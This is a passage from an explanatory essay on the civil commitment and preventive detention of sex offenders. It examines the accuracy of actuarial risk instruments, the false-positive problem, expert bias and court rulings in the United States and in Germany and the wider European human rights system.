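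The Static-99R is moderately good at distinguishing men who sexually reoffend from those who do not. Phenix and colleagues put its AUC at 0.69 to 0.70, and *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend*, a 2022 study, cites later averages of 0.66 to 0.68 from samples of more than 15,000 men. Careful scoring seems to help. The AUC was 0.80 for community supervision officers who had completed all the assessments requested of them and 0.68 for those who had not, though the more diligent officers may also have differed in other ways.

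Calibration is weaker because reoffending rates vary from place to place. Sandbukt, Skardhamar and colleagues (2020) followed 858 men released from Norwegian prisons after sentences for sexual offenses. Over an average of about six years, 29 (3.4 percent) reoffended sexually. Men with higher scores reoffended more often, so the ranking worked, but the overall rate was about half the five-year rate in the workbook's samples. A Norwegian court that relied on the workbook's percentages would probably overestimate the danger.

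*A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders* tested the instrument in Sweden and had better results than most, with an AUC of 0.79. Its five-year figures imply that 11 of 100 men reoffended. A cutoff score of 6 flagged eight of the 11, but it also flagged 23 of the 89 who did not reoffend, so only about a quarter of the flagged men reoffended. The instrument's norms had predicted roughly 1.4 times as many reoffenders as there were. The study included so few men that one or two more offenses would have changed these percentages noticeably.

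Instruments that predict violence in general have a similar record. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) pooled data on 24,827 people in 73 samples, about 24 percent of whom offended over roughly four years. In the typical study of violence instruments, 41 percent of the people rated as higher risk later committed a violent offense. For instruments that predict sexual offenses, the figure was 23 percent. The instruments were much better at identifying people who would not be violent. Typically, 91 percent of those rated as low risk did not commit a violent offense. Fazel and colleagues concluded that courts should not detain or release people on the basis of these instruments alone.

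Later results have not improved much. The revised Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a leading actuarial instrument, has an average AUC of 0.72 for violent reoffending and 0.65 for sexual reoffending. Instruments tend to look better in small studies and in studies by their developers. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed instruments for people leaving secure hospitals because the quality of the evidence was still uncertain, even though hospitals were using them routinely.

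### Why most of the people flagged may be harmless

Suppose a court considers 1,000 people, of whom 10 percent would reoffend, and uses a tool that correctly classifies 70 percent of those who would reoffend and 70 percent of those who would not. The tool flags 70 of the 100 people who would reoffend and wrongly flags 270 of the 900 who would not. Only about one in five of the 340 people it flags would reoffend. The next table repeats the calculation with other base rates.

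| Base rate | Would reoffend | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of those flagged who would reoffend | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 21 | 291 | 7% | 9 |
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 270 | 21% | 30 |
| 30% | 300 | 210 | 210 | 50% | 90 |
| 50% | 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% | 150 |

If *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of the whole group who would reoffend, the tool correctly flags 0.7 × *b* of the group and wrongly flags 0.3 × (1 − *b*). These are equal when *b* is 0.3, so half of the people flagged would reoffend at a base rate of 30 percent, and fewer than half would at any lower rate.

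Defenders of SVP laws can fairly reply that prosecutors seek to commit only the men who look most dangerous, so the base rate should be higher than among all sex offenders. In the workbook's high-risk samples, 28 percent of the men reoffended within ten years, which is close to the figure in the third row. However, men selected this way already resemble one another on the facts the instrument counts, so it is less able to distinguish among them.

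The example also overstates the tool's accuracy. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an instrument with an AUC of 0.70 could correctly classify about 65 percent of each group, not 70 percent.

A court can reduce false positives by raising the cutoff score, but it will then miss more of the people who would reoffend. The right cutoff depends on how bad it is to confine a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one, which data can't settle.

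### How likely is "likely"?

States define the required level of danger differently. Washington's SVP law requires a finding that the person would "more probably than not" commit another act of predatory sexual violence, which means a chance above 50 percent. California's Supreme Court ruled in *People v. Superior Court (Ghilotti)* (2002) that "likely" in the state's SVP law means a serious and well-founded risk, which can be below 50 percent. South Carolina's law requires that a person be "likely to engage in acts of sexual violence" unless confined.

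Few men meet a 50 percent threshold on the Static-99R alone. In the workbook's main table, the 20-year rate first passes 50 percent at a score of 8, which only about 1.5 percent of sex offenders reach or exceed. In the high-risk table, it first passes 50 percent at a score of 7, where the rate is 51.1 percent, compared with 40.2 percent in the main table. Whether a man who scores 7 is more likely than not to reoffend therefore depends on the table used. It depends just as much on the time period, which SVP laws often do not specify. No score in either table has a five-year rate as high as 50 percent.

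An evaluator who tells a Washington jury that a man will more probably than not reoffend usually has to rely on more than the man's Static-99R score. He may point to undetected offenses, strong deviant interests or failed treatment. These can be good reasons, since the Static-99R omits much that affects risk. But the evaluator is again relying partly on clinical judgment, and the jury may be unable to tell how much of the forecast comes from the instrument.

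Nebraska's experience suggests that commitment does not always require an unusually high risk. McLawsen and colleagues examined 138 cases in which prosecutors had sought commitment. The state's mental health boards released four of the men unconditionally and ordered treatment for the other 134, including 14 as outpatients. The men scored in the middle range on risk instruments, substantially lower than committed men in other states. Nebraska's law, which asks whether a man's disorder makes him more likely to offend and whether he is "substantially unable" to control himself, may explain some of the difference.

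### Does a group's rate apply to one man?

Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in *Precision of Actuarial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2007) that the margin of error for an individual is so wide that his group's reoffending rate is almost meaningless when applied to him. Statisticians objected that this misunderstands the rate's purpose. If 25 percent of men with a certain score reoffend, 25 percent can be the best estimate of any one man's risk before anyone knows what he will do. Doctors also rely on group rates when they prescribe a drug to prevent a heart attack.

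A more serious difficulty is that every man belongs to many groups. The man in the example scored 6, but he may also have been singled out for intensive treatment or have had no contact with children. Each group can have a different rate, and the instrument does not determine which to use. More research can narrow the choice but can't eliminate it.

A psychiatrist's judgment has the same problem as the instrument. A psychiatrist who says that a patient is dangerous also relies on what similar patients did, usually without counting them. The group's rate at least gives the defense a specific figure to challenge. With either method, whether a one-in-four or even a three-in-four chance could justify confinement remains a moral question.

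### Experts and the side that hired them

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues found in 2009 that opposing experts in Texas sexually violent predator cases often gave the same man scores that were further apart than an instrument with fixed rules should produce. The state's experts tended to score men higher than defense experts did, especially on instruments that required more judgment. Lawyers could have caused this pattern by choosing experts who were already inclined to agree with them.

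In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ruled out that explanation with an experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. The prosecution group tended to give higher scores. The largest difference, on a checklist for psychopathy, was 0.85 standard deviations. Differences on the Static-99R were smaller, probably because it relies mostly on official records. The experts had no long relationship with a lawyer and nothing to gain from a verdict, so the pressure in real cases may be greater.

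An expert can also affect the outcome through the way they describe a score. A man with a score of 6 is "well above average" in risk and 3.8 times as likely to reoffend as a man with the middle score of 2. He also has about an 82 percent chance of no new sexual charge or conviction within five years. All of these statements are correct, but Helmus and colleagues report that people see more danger in risk levels and ratios than in percentages. They advise evaluators not to select figures to steer readers toward a conclusion.

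### The Supreme Court and the psychiatrists

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the accuracy of predictions of dangerousness most directly in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a death penalty case. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer, and it could sentence him to death only if it found that he would probably commit more violence. Two psychiatrists testified for the state. Neither had examined Barefoot, and both answered questions about a hypothetical man with his history. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance of future violence at "one hundred percent and absolute".

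The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that psychiatrists were wrong in about two out of three predictions of long-term violence. The Court still upheld the sentence, six to three. Justice Byron White wrote that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and that excluding all such testimony would be like asking the justices "to disinvent the wheel". Texas jurors already had to predict danger, and he saw little sense in barring psychiatrists from helping them. He also pointed out that civil commitment depended on the same kind of prediction, and that the defense could call its own experts and leave jurors to decide whom to believe.

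Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that testimony that is usually wrong doesn't help a jury find the truth. He thought jurors would trust a doctor's certainty and that cross-examination could not undo the damage. Blackmun had the stronger argument about Grigson, since no research could support a claim of 100 percent. White's strongest point was that if predictions of danger were too unreliable for any court to hear, states could hardly commit anyone as dangerous, a conclusion none of the justices was prepared to accept. But a court can allow predictions and still exclude a particular method that does not work.

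### A test that South Carolina rejected

South Carolina's highest court excluded one such method in May 2026. Andy Hyman had pleaded guilty to sexual offenses against minors in 1997 and 2016, and the state wanted to commit him when his second sentence ended. Marie Gehle, chief psychologist at the state's Office of Mental Health, diagnosed pedophilic disorder but concluded that he did not pose a heightened risk. State law lets either side seek a second opinion if it dislikes the first, so the state turned to Emily Gottfried of the Medical University of South Carolina, who made the same diagnosis but thought Hyman should be committed.

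The experts agreed that Hyman's Static-99R score put him at average risk for a sex offender, but they disagreed about penile plethysmography, which Gottfried used and Gehle's office refused to use. The test uses a gauge to measure changes in the circumference of a man's penis while he sees and hears sexual and nonsexual material. Gottfried told the jury that it was "the gold standard" for measuring arousal and a strong predictor of future offending. The state argued that Hyman's result was enough "in and of itself" to justify confining him, and the jury agreed after 22 minutes.

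The South Carolina Supreme Court's *In re the Care and Treatment of Andy Eugene Hyman* held unanimously that results from sexual arousal tests are generally inadmissible until the science improves. The main problem was that laboratories follow no common procedure, and each chooses its own material and threshold for arousal. Research suggested a threshold of 2.5 millimeters. Gottfried's laboratory used 5 to avoid false positives, but the justices knew of no study showing that the higher figure worked better. Men can also suppress or produce a response, error rates reach about 20 percent, and the same man can get a different result a few months later. The court ordered a new commitment trial.

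The justices added that they would have excluded the test even if it had been reliable enough to meet the first requirement, because a measurement in millimeters makes a doubtful inference look objective. Their worry about jurors is similar to Blackmun's. The ruling is consistent with *Barefoot*, which set a constitutional minimum and left states free to adopt stricter rules of evidence.

The test may still have other uses. Gehle thought it could help in treatment, where a mistake does less harm, and one actuarial instrument for sex offenders, the SORAG, includes its results among its 14 items. But it added little to the case against Hyman. Both experts had already diagnosed pedophilic disorder, so the jury knew he was attracted to children and needed to know how likely he was to act on that attraction. In the workbook's main table, men with average scores have a 20-year rate of about 6 to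 13 percent. At a new trial, the state will have to explain why Hyman's risk is much higher than that, or persuade the jury that a risk of that size makes him "likely" to offend.

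## What happened when people judged dangerous went free?

The best evidence on whether predictions of dangerousness are right comes from people whom officials wanted to keep but had to release, because a court ordered it or because the case for holding them failed. People who stay locked up have no chance to show that the experts were wrong about them. Ordinary releases don't settle the question either, because courts and hospitals let out the people they think safest, and a low rate of reoffending may only mean that they chose well.

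### The Baxstrom patients

The largest early test began with Johnnie Baxstrom, whom a New York court sent to prison for assault in 1958. Doctors found him mentally ill during his sentence, and the state moved him to Dannemora, a hospital run by the prison system. His sentence ended in December 1961, but the state kept him there because psychiatrists thought him too dangerous for a civil hospital. He wrote his own petition for release, and in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966) the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection by not giving him the jury review available to other people facing civil commitment. A jury freed him that May, and he died of epileptic seizures in early June.

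The ruling forced New York to move 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to 18 civil hospitals, where the staff feared them. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza, researchers at the state's mental hygiene department, tracked what happened next. They obtained hospital records for all 967 and studied 246 patients in detail, a random fifth of the men and all 47 women.

Steadman reported in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973) that the patients caused much less trouble than almost anyone had expected. Only 26 of the 967 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane between 1966 and 1970. A fifth of the sample had a record of assault in those four years, mostly inside the civil hospitals. The hospitals released 121 of the sampled patients, who spent an average of 28.5 months in the community. Police arrested 21 of them (17 percent), and courts convicted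 nine (7 percent). Their 17 convictions included three felonies: grand larceny, robbery and possession of a dangerous weapon.

Arrests are a poor measure of violence, since many were for offenses such as public drunkenness, while some violent patients went back to a hospital without being charged. Steadman and Cocozza therefore also counted violent acts that led to either an arrest or a return to the hospital. Of 98 released patients, 14 had been violent. Most of these were under 50 and had more serious criminal records. A rule based on age and criminal record would have identified 11 of the 14, but it would also have flagged 25 patients who were not violent. Counting the three violent patients it missed, the rule would have been wrong about 28 patients, compared with 14 for a prediction that nobody would be violent.

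These results show that New York was holding many people in maximum security who did not need to be there. They are weaker evidence about psychiatric forecasts in general. Psychiatrists had declined to approve the patients' transfer to civil hospitals, but had not predicted that each one would attack someone. Half the patients were still in civil hospitals after four years, so doctors there had again chosen whom to release. The patients were also middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane. Steadman warned that they were unlike the much younger defendants these hospitals were then admitting.

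The psychiatrists' choices did have some value. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved 359 other patients for transfer from the same hospitals. Police rearrested 12 percent of those later released, compared with 17 percent of the Baxstrom group. Of the 359, 6 percent had a recorded assault. But the men in the approved group were about ten years older, which could account for much of the difference.

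Pennsylvania soon provided a second test. In *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971), a federal court ruled against the state's procedures for holding patients at Farview, its maximum-security hospital, and 586 of them moved to civil hospitals. Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby followed 438 of these patients after release. About 14 percent injured someone within four years, a share similar to New York's.

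### A California study that officials stopped

The New York and Pennsylvania patients had varied criminal records. SVP laws are meant to pick out a narrower group with an unusually high risk of sexual violence, so that group has to be studied separately. California's law unintentionally made this possible. Until 2006, commitments there lasted only two years, after which the state had to prove its case again. Some men were released because an evaluator changed his mind, a judge found too little evidence, or a jury rejected the state's case.

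Jesus Padilla, a psychologist at Atascadero State Hospital, set out to compare treated men with untreated ones. He began with 121 men who had left without significant treatment. At least two state evaluators had found that each man qualified for commitment. Padilla found usable records for 93 of them, who had spent an average of just under five years in the community. Police had arrested six of the 93, or 6.5 percent, for a new sex crime involving contact with a victim. Lave and Zimring reconstruct the study from memos, emails and testimony in *Assessing the Real Risk of Sexually Violent Predators* (2018).

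Padilla had expected a rate of 37 or 38 percent. The men's average score on the Static-99 was 6, and the norms of the time put the five-year reconviction rate for that score at 36 percent. The estimate was too high partly because the Static-99 did not then adjust for middle age. On the revised version, a 50-year-old with the same record would score 5, for which the main table now gives a five-year rate of 12.8 percent, still about twice the rate Padilla found.

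In 2006 a public defender called Padilla to testify about the results, over the objections of the state's Department of Mental Health. Officials then halted the study and accused Padilla and his colleague, Kabe Russell, of looking up criminal records illegally. An investigator cleared both men in May 2007, but a month later the hospital's new head ended the project and barred Padilla from using the data. Someone destroyed the paper files. Padilla and Russell spent more than 18 months applying to restart the work and were sent from office to office before the hospital refused.

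The official explanation was that the researchers needed separate approval to see criminal records. Lave and Zimring doubt this, because the investigator had found nothing wrong. They suspect that the department was protecting a program with a budget of $147 million a year, but concede that they cannot know. Nobody can now check Padilla's figures. The state eventually gave Lave and Zimring some data files, but Padilla told them the files had been altered, and he died in 2013. Voters had meanwhile made California's commitments indefinite, so there would be no new cases like these to study.

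### Why Washington found a higher rate

The study that best supports these laws comes from Washington. Cheryl Milloy's *Six-Year Follow-Up of 135 Released Sex Offenders Recommended for Commitment* (Washington State Institute for Public Policy, 2007) covers men whom officials recommended for commitment between 1990 and 1999 but whom prosecutors never petitioned to commit. Within six years, 31 of the 135 (23 percent) had a new conviction for a felony sex offense. Among all Washington sex offenders who entered the community between 1994 and 1998, the five-year rate was 2.7 percent. The state's screening had found an unusually risky group, although more than three-quarters of the men had no new felony sex conviction during the follow-up.

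Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two states. Given the small samples, Padilla's result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3 to 13 percent, and Milloy's with 17 to 31 percent.

Age is the explanation Lave and Zimring favor. Padilla testified that his men averaged about 50, while the Washington men averaged 38. The Washington results by age look like this:

| Age at release or referral | Men | Convicted of a new felony sex offense within six years |
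|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| 30–39 | 57 | 10 (18%) |
| 40–49 | 34 | 10 (29%) |
| 50 or older | 16 | 0 |

Larger studies find that sexual reoffending declines with age, so age probably explains much of the gap between California and Washington, but not necessarily all of it. Lave and Zimring go too far when they conclude that, once age is taken into account, the California data are "perfectly consistent" with Washington's. In Washington, men in their forties reoffended more often than men in their thirties. If half of Padilla's men were in their forties and half were older, then at Washington's rates about 15 percent would have had a new conviction within six years, or about 12 percent in the time Padilla covered, which is nearly twice his result. And 16 men are too few to establish that the risk after 50 is close to zero.

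The choice of outcome explains very little of the difference between the two rates. Padilla counted arrests for contact offenses, whereas Milloy counted felony convictions, including eight for offenses such as possessing child pornography or sexual communication with a minor. Removing those eight lowers the Washington rate to 17 percent. But using Padilla's measure brings it back to about 23 percent, because some men arrested for rape were convicted only of assault or another nonsexual crime.

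Differences in follow-up make the gap harder to explain. Padilla subtracted any time the men in his study spent back in custody, while Milloy counted six calendar years for everyone, including the eight men whom Washington later committed. Padilla also telephoned prosecutors to ask about new arrests instead of relying on databases alone, so he should have found more offenses than Milloy did, but he found fewer.

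Supervision is harder to assess. Padilla described his men as free of formal supervision under the commitment law, and he considered supervision "a great deterrent". But he also mentioned men who went back into custody for parole violations, so at least some were supervised on parole. Milloy did not compare men with and without supervision.

The cases also ended at different stages in the two states. In Washington, prosecutors decided not to file, perhaps sometimes because the evidence of a mental abnormality was thin rather than because the man seemed safe. California had already held its men in a locked hospital, and some left because an evaluator, judge or jury was no longer convinced that they were dangerous. The men released could therefore have been lower-risk, though their average age and Static-99 score matched those of the men who stayed. Padilla also could not use the records of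 28 men. If they reoffended at Washington's rate, the figure for the whole group would be about 10 percent.

Lastly, the Washington men were released earlier, when detected sexual reoffending was more common. In Minnesota, 16.7 percent of sex offenders released in 1990 had a new sex conviction within three years, compared with 2.5 percent of those released in 2002. Washington's high rate may therefore be partly specific to the early 1990s, and a state should not assume it would find the same rate today.

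### Florida and the other near misses

Almost no studies have followed people whom a state committed and then released. Lave and Zimring report that Wilson, Looman and colleagues did so in 2012 with 31 men from Florida's commitment center. Only one of them (3.2 percent) committed a new sexual offense within about two and a half years, although the Static-99 had projected 26.2 percent. With so few men, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 17 percent, and two and a half years is a short follow-up. These men had also completed treatment and persuaded someone to release them, so we can infer little from their record about people who are still committed.

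The other studies, like Milloy's, cover men who came close to commitment.

| State | Group | Men | Follow-up | New sexual offense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Found to qualify, then released without treatment | 93 | 4.7 years on average | 6.5% arrested |
| Florida | Released from commitment | 31 | About 2.5 years | 3.2% reoffended |
| Minnesota | Referred to prosecutors but not committed | 261 | 4 years | 6.5% convicted |
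| New Jersey | Recommended by two evaluators but not committed | 102 | 6.5 years on average | 10.5% convicted |
| Washington | Recommended, but no petition filed | 135 | 6 years | 23% convicted of a felony |

New York researchers looked at men released before the state's law existed who resembled those the state later came close to committing. Police rearrested 11.6 percent of them for a sex crime within five years. Washington's rate is unusually high, but still far below what lawmakers had heard. When Kansas debated its SVP law in 1994, a legislator testified, without naming a study, that such people would reoffend "50% to 90% of the time" if they had the opportunity.

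The largest such group is 710 Florida men whom the state's experts had recommended for commitment and who later went free. Montaldi (2015), who ran the Florida program in 2012 and 2013, studied them in *A Study of the Efficacy of the Sexually Violent Predator Act*. Most had never been committed, and many had been out for five to 14 years. Montaldi found reoffending rates comparable to those in other states and no clear effect of treatment. Florida's law had required officials to carry out a long-term study of whether it worked. Legislators removed that requirement in 2014, after a newspaper criticized the program for letting predators go, and asked for yearly reoffending figures instead.

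### What would committed men have done?

Men who narrowly escape commitment may be less dangerous than those whom courts commit. In *To what extent does civil commitment reduce sexual recidivism?* (2013), Grant Duwe, a researcher at the Minnesota Department of Corrections, tried to estimate what committed men would have done if released. He studied 105 men who went straight from Minnesota prisons into civil commitment between 2004 and 2006.

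Duwe first used the MnSOST-3, an actuarial instrument whose score is a predicted chance of conviction for a new contact sex offense within four years. The 105 committed men averaged 9.2 percent, so about ten would have had a new conviction if released. Duwe could check the instrument against men who had gone free in the same years. For men the department had referred to prosecutors but courts had not committed, it predicted 5.6 percent and the actual rate was 6.5 percent. For men the department had not referred, it predicted 3.1 percent and the actual rate was 2.2 percent. Allowing for error, Duwe put the four-year rate for the committed men at between 5 and 16 percent.

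Like the New York bail simulations, this estimate assumes that a confined man would have behaved like a released man with the same recorded facts. If courts committed men because of real warning signs that the instrument leaves out, 9.2 percent is too low.

Four years is a short period for a decision that may last a lifetime, so Duwe turned to 220 sex offenders released in the early 1990s. Within four years, courts had convicted 12.3 percent of them of a new sex offense. By the end of 2010, after an average of 18 years, police had rearrested 28.6 percent for one. Duwe fitted a curve to the last few years of that record and extended it to 50 years, when the rearrest rate would reach 37.5 percent. That is 3.05 times the four-year conviction rate. He then applied the same ratio to the committed men:

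9.2% × (37.5 ÷ 12.3) = 28.0%

The lifetime figure also assumes that the ratio from the early 1990s still held for men leaving prison a decade or more later. By then Minnesota supervised sex offenders more closely and sent them back to prison more readily, and the four-year conviction rate had fallen from 12.3 percent to about 3 percent. Nobody knows whether supervision prevents offenses for good or only delays them. If it delays them, the ratio for the later group should be higher.

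The other assumption is that the curve keeps rising as it did between about 15 and 19 years after release. Duwe could not observe the later years, when most of the men would be over 50, but nearly a quarter of the predicted lifetime rearrests fall in them. If reoffending almost stops at that age, the estimate is too high. His figure for the first 20 years, which needs little extrapolation, is 21.9 percent.

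Duwe gives a range of 21 to 36 percent for the lifetime rate, but he calculated it as if he had observed the 28 percent rate among 105 men. Multiplying his four-year range by the same ratio gives 16 to 47 percent, which still leaves out any error in the ratio. The 28 percent figure counts arrests, and his lifetime estimate for convictions is 17.6 percent.

By Duwe's main estimate, about 29 of the 105 men (28 percent) would eventually have been arrested for another sex offense, which leaves 76 false positives, or about 2.6 for every true positive. At 36 percent, the top of his range, there would still be nearly two. A 28 percent chance falls well short of Washington's "more probably than not" standard, but some people would think it high enough when the harm is rape. In the shorter term, confining all 105 lowered the four-year conviction rate among Minnesota's released sex offenders from 3.2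 to 2.8 percent. Confinement then cost $120,000 a year per man, so four years for the group came to about $50 million, or $5 million for each man who would have been convicted again in that time.

### Did sex crime fall in states with these laws?

If SVP laws prevent a lot of sexual violence, states with them should have less of it than states without them. In *Do Sexually Violent Predator Laws Violate Double Jeopardy or Substantive Due Process?*, Lave and McCrary (2013) tested this using several decades of US state data on forcible rape, child sexual abuse, killings connected with sex crimes, and gonorrhea, which researchers use as a rough sign of sexual abuse. According to Lave and Zimring's summary, the laws had no discernible effect on any of these.

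This result means less than it seems to, because confining so few people would have a tiny effect. In 2016 the states together held 5,355 people under commitment orders. If they were free, about 1.4 percent of them, or roughly 75 people, would be arrested for a sex crime in a typical year at Padilla's rate. At the Washington rate of nearly 4 percent, it would be about 200. Police in the United States recorded more than 90,000 rapes that year. Even if each of those 200 people committed five recorded rapes, they would add only about 1 percent to the total. State crime rates often change by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons, so a comparison between states could detect only a much larger effect.

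The comparison is more useful for testing whether the laws deter other people. Duwe points out that the threat of commitment might deter sex offenders who are already free. If it deterred many of them, the effect could appear in statewide figures even though few people are confined. Lave and McCrary's finding counts against a large deterrent effect but does not rule out a modest one, partly because many states lengthened prison sentences and set up sex offender registries in the same years, so the effect of any single law is hard to isolate.

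### Offenses that nobody reports

Defenders of commitment reply that all the low figures count only offenses that reach the police. Victims said the police knew about roughly a fifth of rapes and sexual assaults in some recent federal surveys and about half in others, and many reports never lead to an arrest. Duwe calls sex offenses the most underreported type of crime and thinks 36 percent, the top of his range, may be a more reasonable lifetime estimate than 28 percent.

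The gap between the true and recorded rates of reoffending depends on how often each man offends. If each offense has a 10 percent chance of leading to an arrest, a man who offends five times has a 41 percent chance of at least one arrest (1 − 0.9⁵). If every reoffender in Padilla's group had offended five times, the recorded 6.5 percent would mean that about 16 percent had reoffended, compared with 65 percent if each had offended only once. SVP laws are meant to catch men who are supposed to be persistent, so the lower figure is more plausible for them. Police may also catch known sex offenders more easily than other people, because their names, addresses and often DNA are on file.

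Hidden offenses don't explain why the forecasts were too high, however. The Static-99's norms also counted only recorded offenses, yet they predicted far more of them than Padilla or the Florida researchers found. Hidden offenses also don't explain why Washington's rate was more than three times California's, unless victims or police in California were much less likely to act. They do mean that every rate in this research is a minimum, and that a man with no new arrest may still have harmed someone. But this doesn't help a court tell which men would offend in secret.

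## How have courts and legislatures outside the United States limited preventive detention?

American courts have mostly upheld confinement after a sentence ends when they found the law authorizing it to be civil, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Hendricks*. Judges in Europe, Australia and New Zealand have heard cases of men with records much like Leroy Hendricks's, and some have paid less attention to the law's label for the confinement than to where the state holds people and what it does for them there.

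### Germany's two tracks

A German criminal court can impose two kinds of sanction for the same crime: a penalty, such as a prison term, which may not exceed what the offender's guilt deserves, and a "measure of correction and prevention", which depends on the danger he poses. Preventive detention is a measure for people who are responsible for their crimes, so it does not normally require a mental illness. The trial court orders it in addition to a prison term, for a repeat offender with a "propensity" to commit serious crimes. Near the end of the prison term, another court checks whether the detention is still necessary.

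The Nazi government introduced preventive detention in Germany in 1933, and German legislators have confirmed it several times since 1945. The current German government argues that it keeps ordinary sentences short, because judges do not have to lengthen a prison term to protect the public. Figures in the European Court of Human Rights' *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018) fit this claim. In 2015 Germany had 2,471 people serving prison terms of ten years or more, while the United Kingdom, with a smaller population, had 16,511. But German sentences could be short for other reasons.

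Until 1998, a first period of preventive detention in Germany could last no more than ten years. The legislature then abolished the limit, even for people already detained. One of them was a man the courts call M., who had spent only a few weeks outside prison since he was old enough to be prosecuted. In 1985, while a patient in a psychiatric hospital, he robbed and tried to murder a woman who had volunteered to spend a day out with him. A court sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered preventive detention, which began in 1991. Ten years later, German courts extended it indefinitely, even though they accepted that he no longer had a serious mental disorder, much like Terry Foucha in Louisiana.

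Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the extension in 2004. It reasoned that preventive detention is not punishment, so the ban on retroactive punishment did not apply. M. then complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears cases under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 7 of the convention forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the person committed the crime. The Strasbourg judges decide for themselves what counts as a penalty.

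In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights decided unanimously that M.'s preventive detention was a penalty. It followed a criminal conviction, and criminal courts ordered and supervised it. M. lived in a separate wing of an ordinary prison, where he could wear his own clothes and had a more comfortable cell, but the judges saw "no substantial difference" from serving a sentence. The prison gave him no more help to become less dangerous than it gave other long-term prisoners. His detention also had no end date and had already lasted more than three times as long as his prison term. The court therefore concluded that Germany had retroactively imposed an additional penalty on him.

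The extension also violated Article 5, which lists the only grounds on which a state may detain anyone. One ground is a conviction, but M.'s conviction had authorized no more than ten years of preventive detention. Another is being "of unsound mind", but the German courts had not relied on that. The list does not include a general aim of preventing crime. The judges awarded M. €50,000. The ruling still allowed a court to order preventive detention at trial under the law in force when the person committed the crime.

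### The requirement of distance from prison

The Federal Constitutional Court (2011) responded on May 4, 2011 by declaring all of Germany's main rules on preventive detention unconstitutional, not just the retroactive ones. The court still did not regard the detention as punishment under German law, but it reasoned that someone who has served their sentence and is detained only for other people's safety makes a "special sacrifice", so the state may take away only their freedom to leave. Their life must therefore be clearly different from a prisoner's, which German lawyers call the *Abstandsgebot*, or distance requirement. The ruling sets out seven minimum conditions.

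| Condition | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| Last resort | Start treatment early in the prison term and, if possible, finish it before the term ends |
| Individual treatment | Examine the person, write a personal plan, and design a new therapy if the standard ones are unlikely to work |
| Motivation | Encourage the person to take part, for example by offering privileges |
| Separation | Use special buildings or wings, with conditions close to ordinary life |
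| Preparation for release | Allow trial periods of leave unless there is a compelling reason not to, and arrange care outside |
| Legal help | Give the person an enforceable right to treatment and someone to help in claiming it |
| Review | Have a court review the case at least once a year, instead of every two years |

Germany was far from meeting these conditions. Only about 30 percent of people in preventive detention were receiving therapy, although nearly 80 percent seemed to need it. Prisons rarely gave these detainees unescorted leave, which left them few chances to show they could be trusted. Prisoners facing preventive detention after their sentences often got no therapy while serving them either. Justice Breyer had made the same complaint about Kansas in a 1997 dissent.

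The Federal Constitutional Court gave legislators until May 31, 2013 to write new rules. Until then, people whose detention had been imposed or extended retroactively could be held only if they had a mental disorder and posed a high risk of committing the most serious violent or sexual offenses. Courts had to release the others in this group by the end of 2011.

German states then built or equipped 12 new centers at a cost of more than €200 million. The one at Straubing, in Bavaria, can hold 84 people and employs seven psychologists, a psychiatrist and seven social workers. Its rooms measure 15 square meters, up from about 10 in the old prison wing, and have a kitchen unit and a bathroom. Residents can leave their rooms from 6 a.m. to 10:30 p.m.

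Under the new law, inadequate treatment can also lead to release, which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to allow in *Seling v. Young*. If a person is not receiving adequate care, the court specifies what the state must offer and sets a deadline of up to six months. If the state misses the deadline and further detention would be disproportionate, the court must release the person under supervision.

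Treatment improved more slowly than the buildings. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee visited two of the new units, at Diez and Freiburg, in late 2013. It praised the accommodation at Diez, but only 24 of the 40 men there were in individual therapy. Freiburg had three psychologists for 58 men, and the standard for Germany's own treatment prisons called for at least six. Staff there said they had no time to work with men unwilling to take part, the group most likely to stay for decades.

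### When treatment changes the answer

In 1997, when he was 19, Daniel Ilnseher strangled a woman who was jogging in a forest. He received a ten-year sentence under the law for young offenders, which did not then allow preventive detention. A new law allowed it from July 12, 2008, just as his sentence was ending, and a court ordered his detention the next year. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned that order in its 2011 ruling. In 2012, after hearing from two outside psychiatrists, the trial court found that he suffered from sexual sadism and ordered his detention again. He moved to the new Straubing center in June 2013.

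The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled against him in 2018. It held that Germany was now detaining him to treat a mental disorder, in a place designed for that purpose, so the detention was no longer a penalty and the ban on retroactive penalties did not apply. But the court added that "ordinary" preventive detention, which is not aimed at treating a disorder, is still a penalty even when people are held in the same new centers.

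This ruling gives states a good reason to provide treatment, but it also makes much depend on a diagnosis. The experts at Ilnseher's first trial had not diagnosed a sexual disorder, and the court found him fully responsible for the murder. Under German case law, the disorder need not be severe enough to reduce criminal responsibility, and a serious antisocial personality disorder can be enough. The objection that American SVP laws treat the same man as both responsible and disordered therefore applies to Germany too. The state also offered Ilnseher treatment at Straubing, but he refused all therapy for his first two years there. One judge dissented from the European Court of Human Rights' decision, arguing that the majority had misunderstood the purpose of preventive detention and underestimated how badly it worked in practice.

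Germany uses preventive detention sparingly. In March 2017 it held 591 people, fewer than Minnesota's sex offender program holds now, although Germany has about 14 times as many residents and its law also covers other violent offenders.

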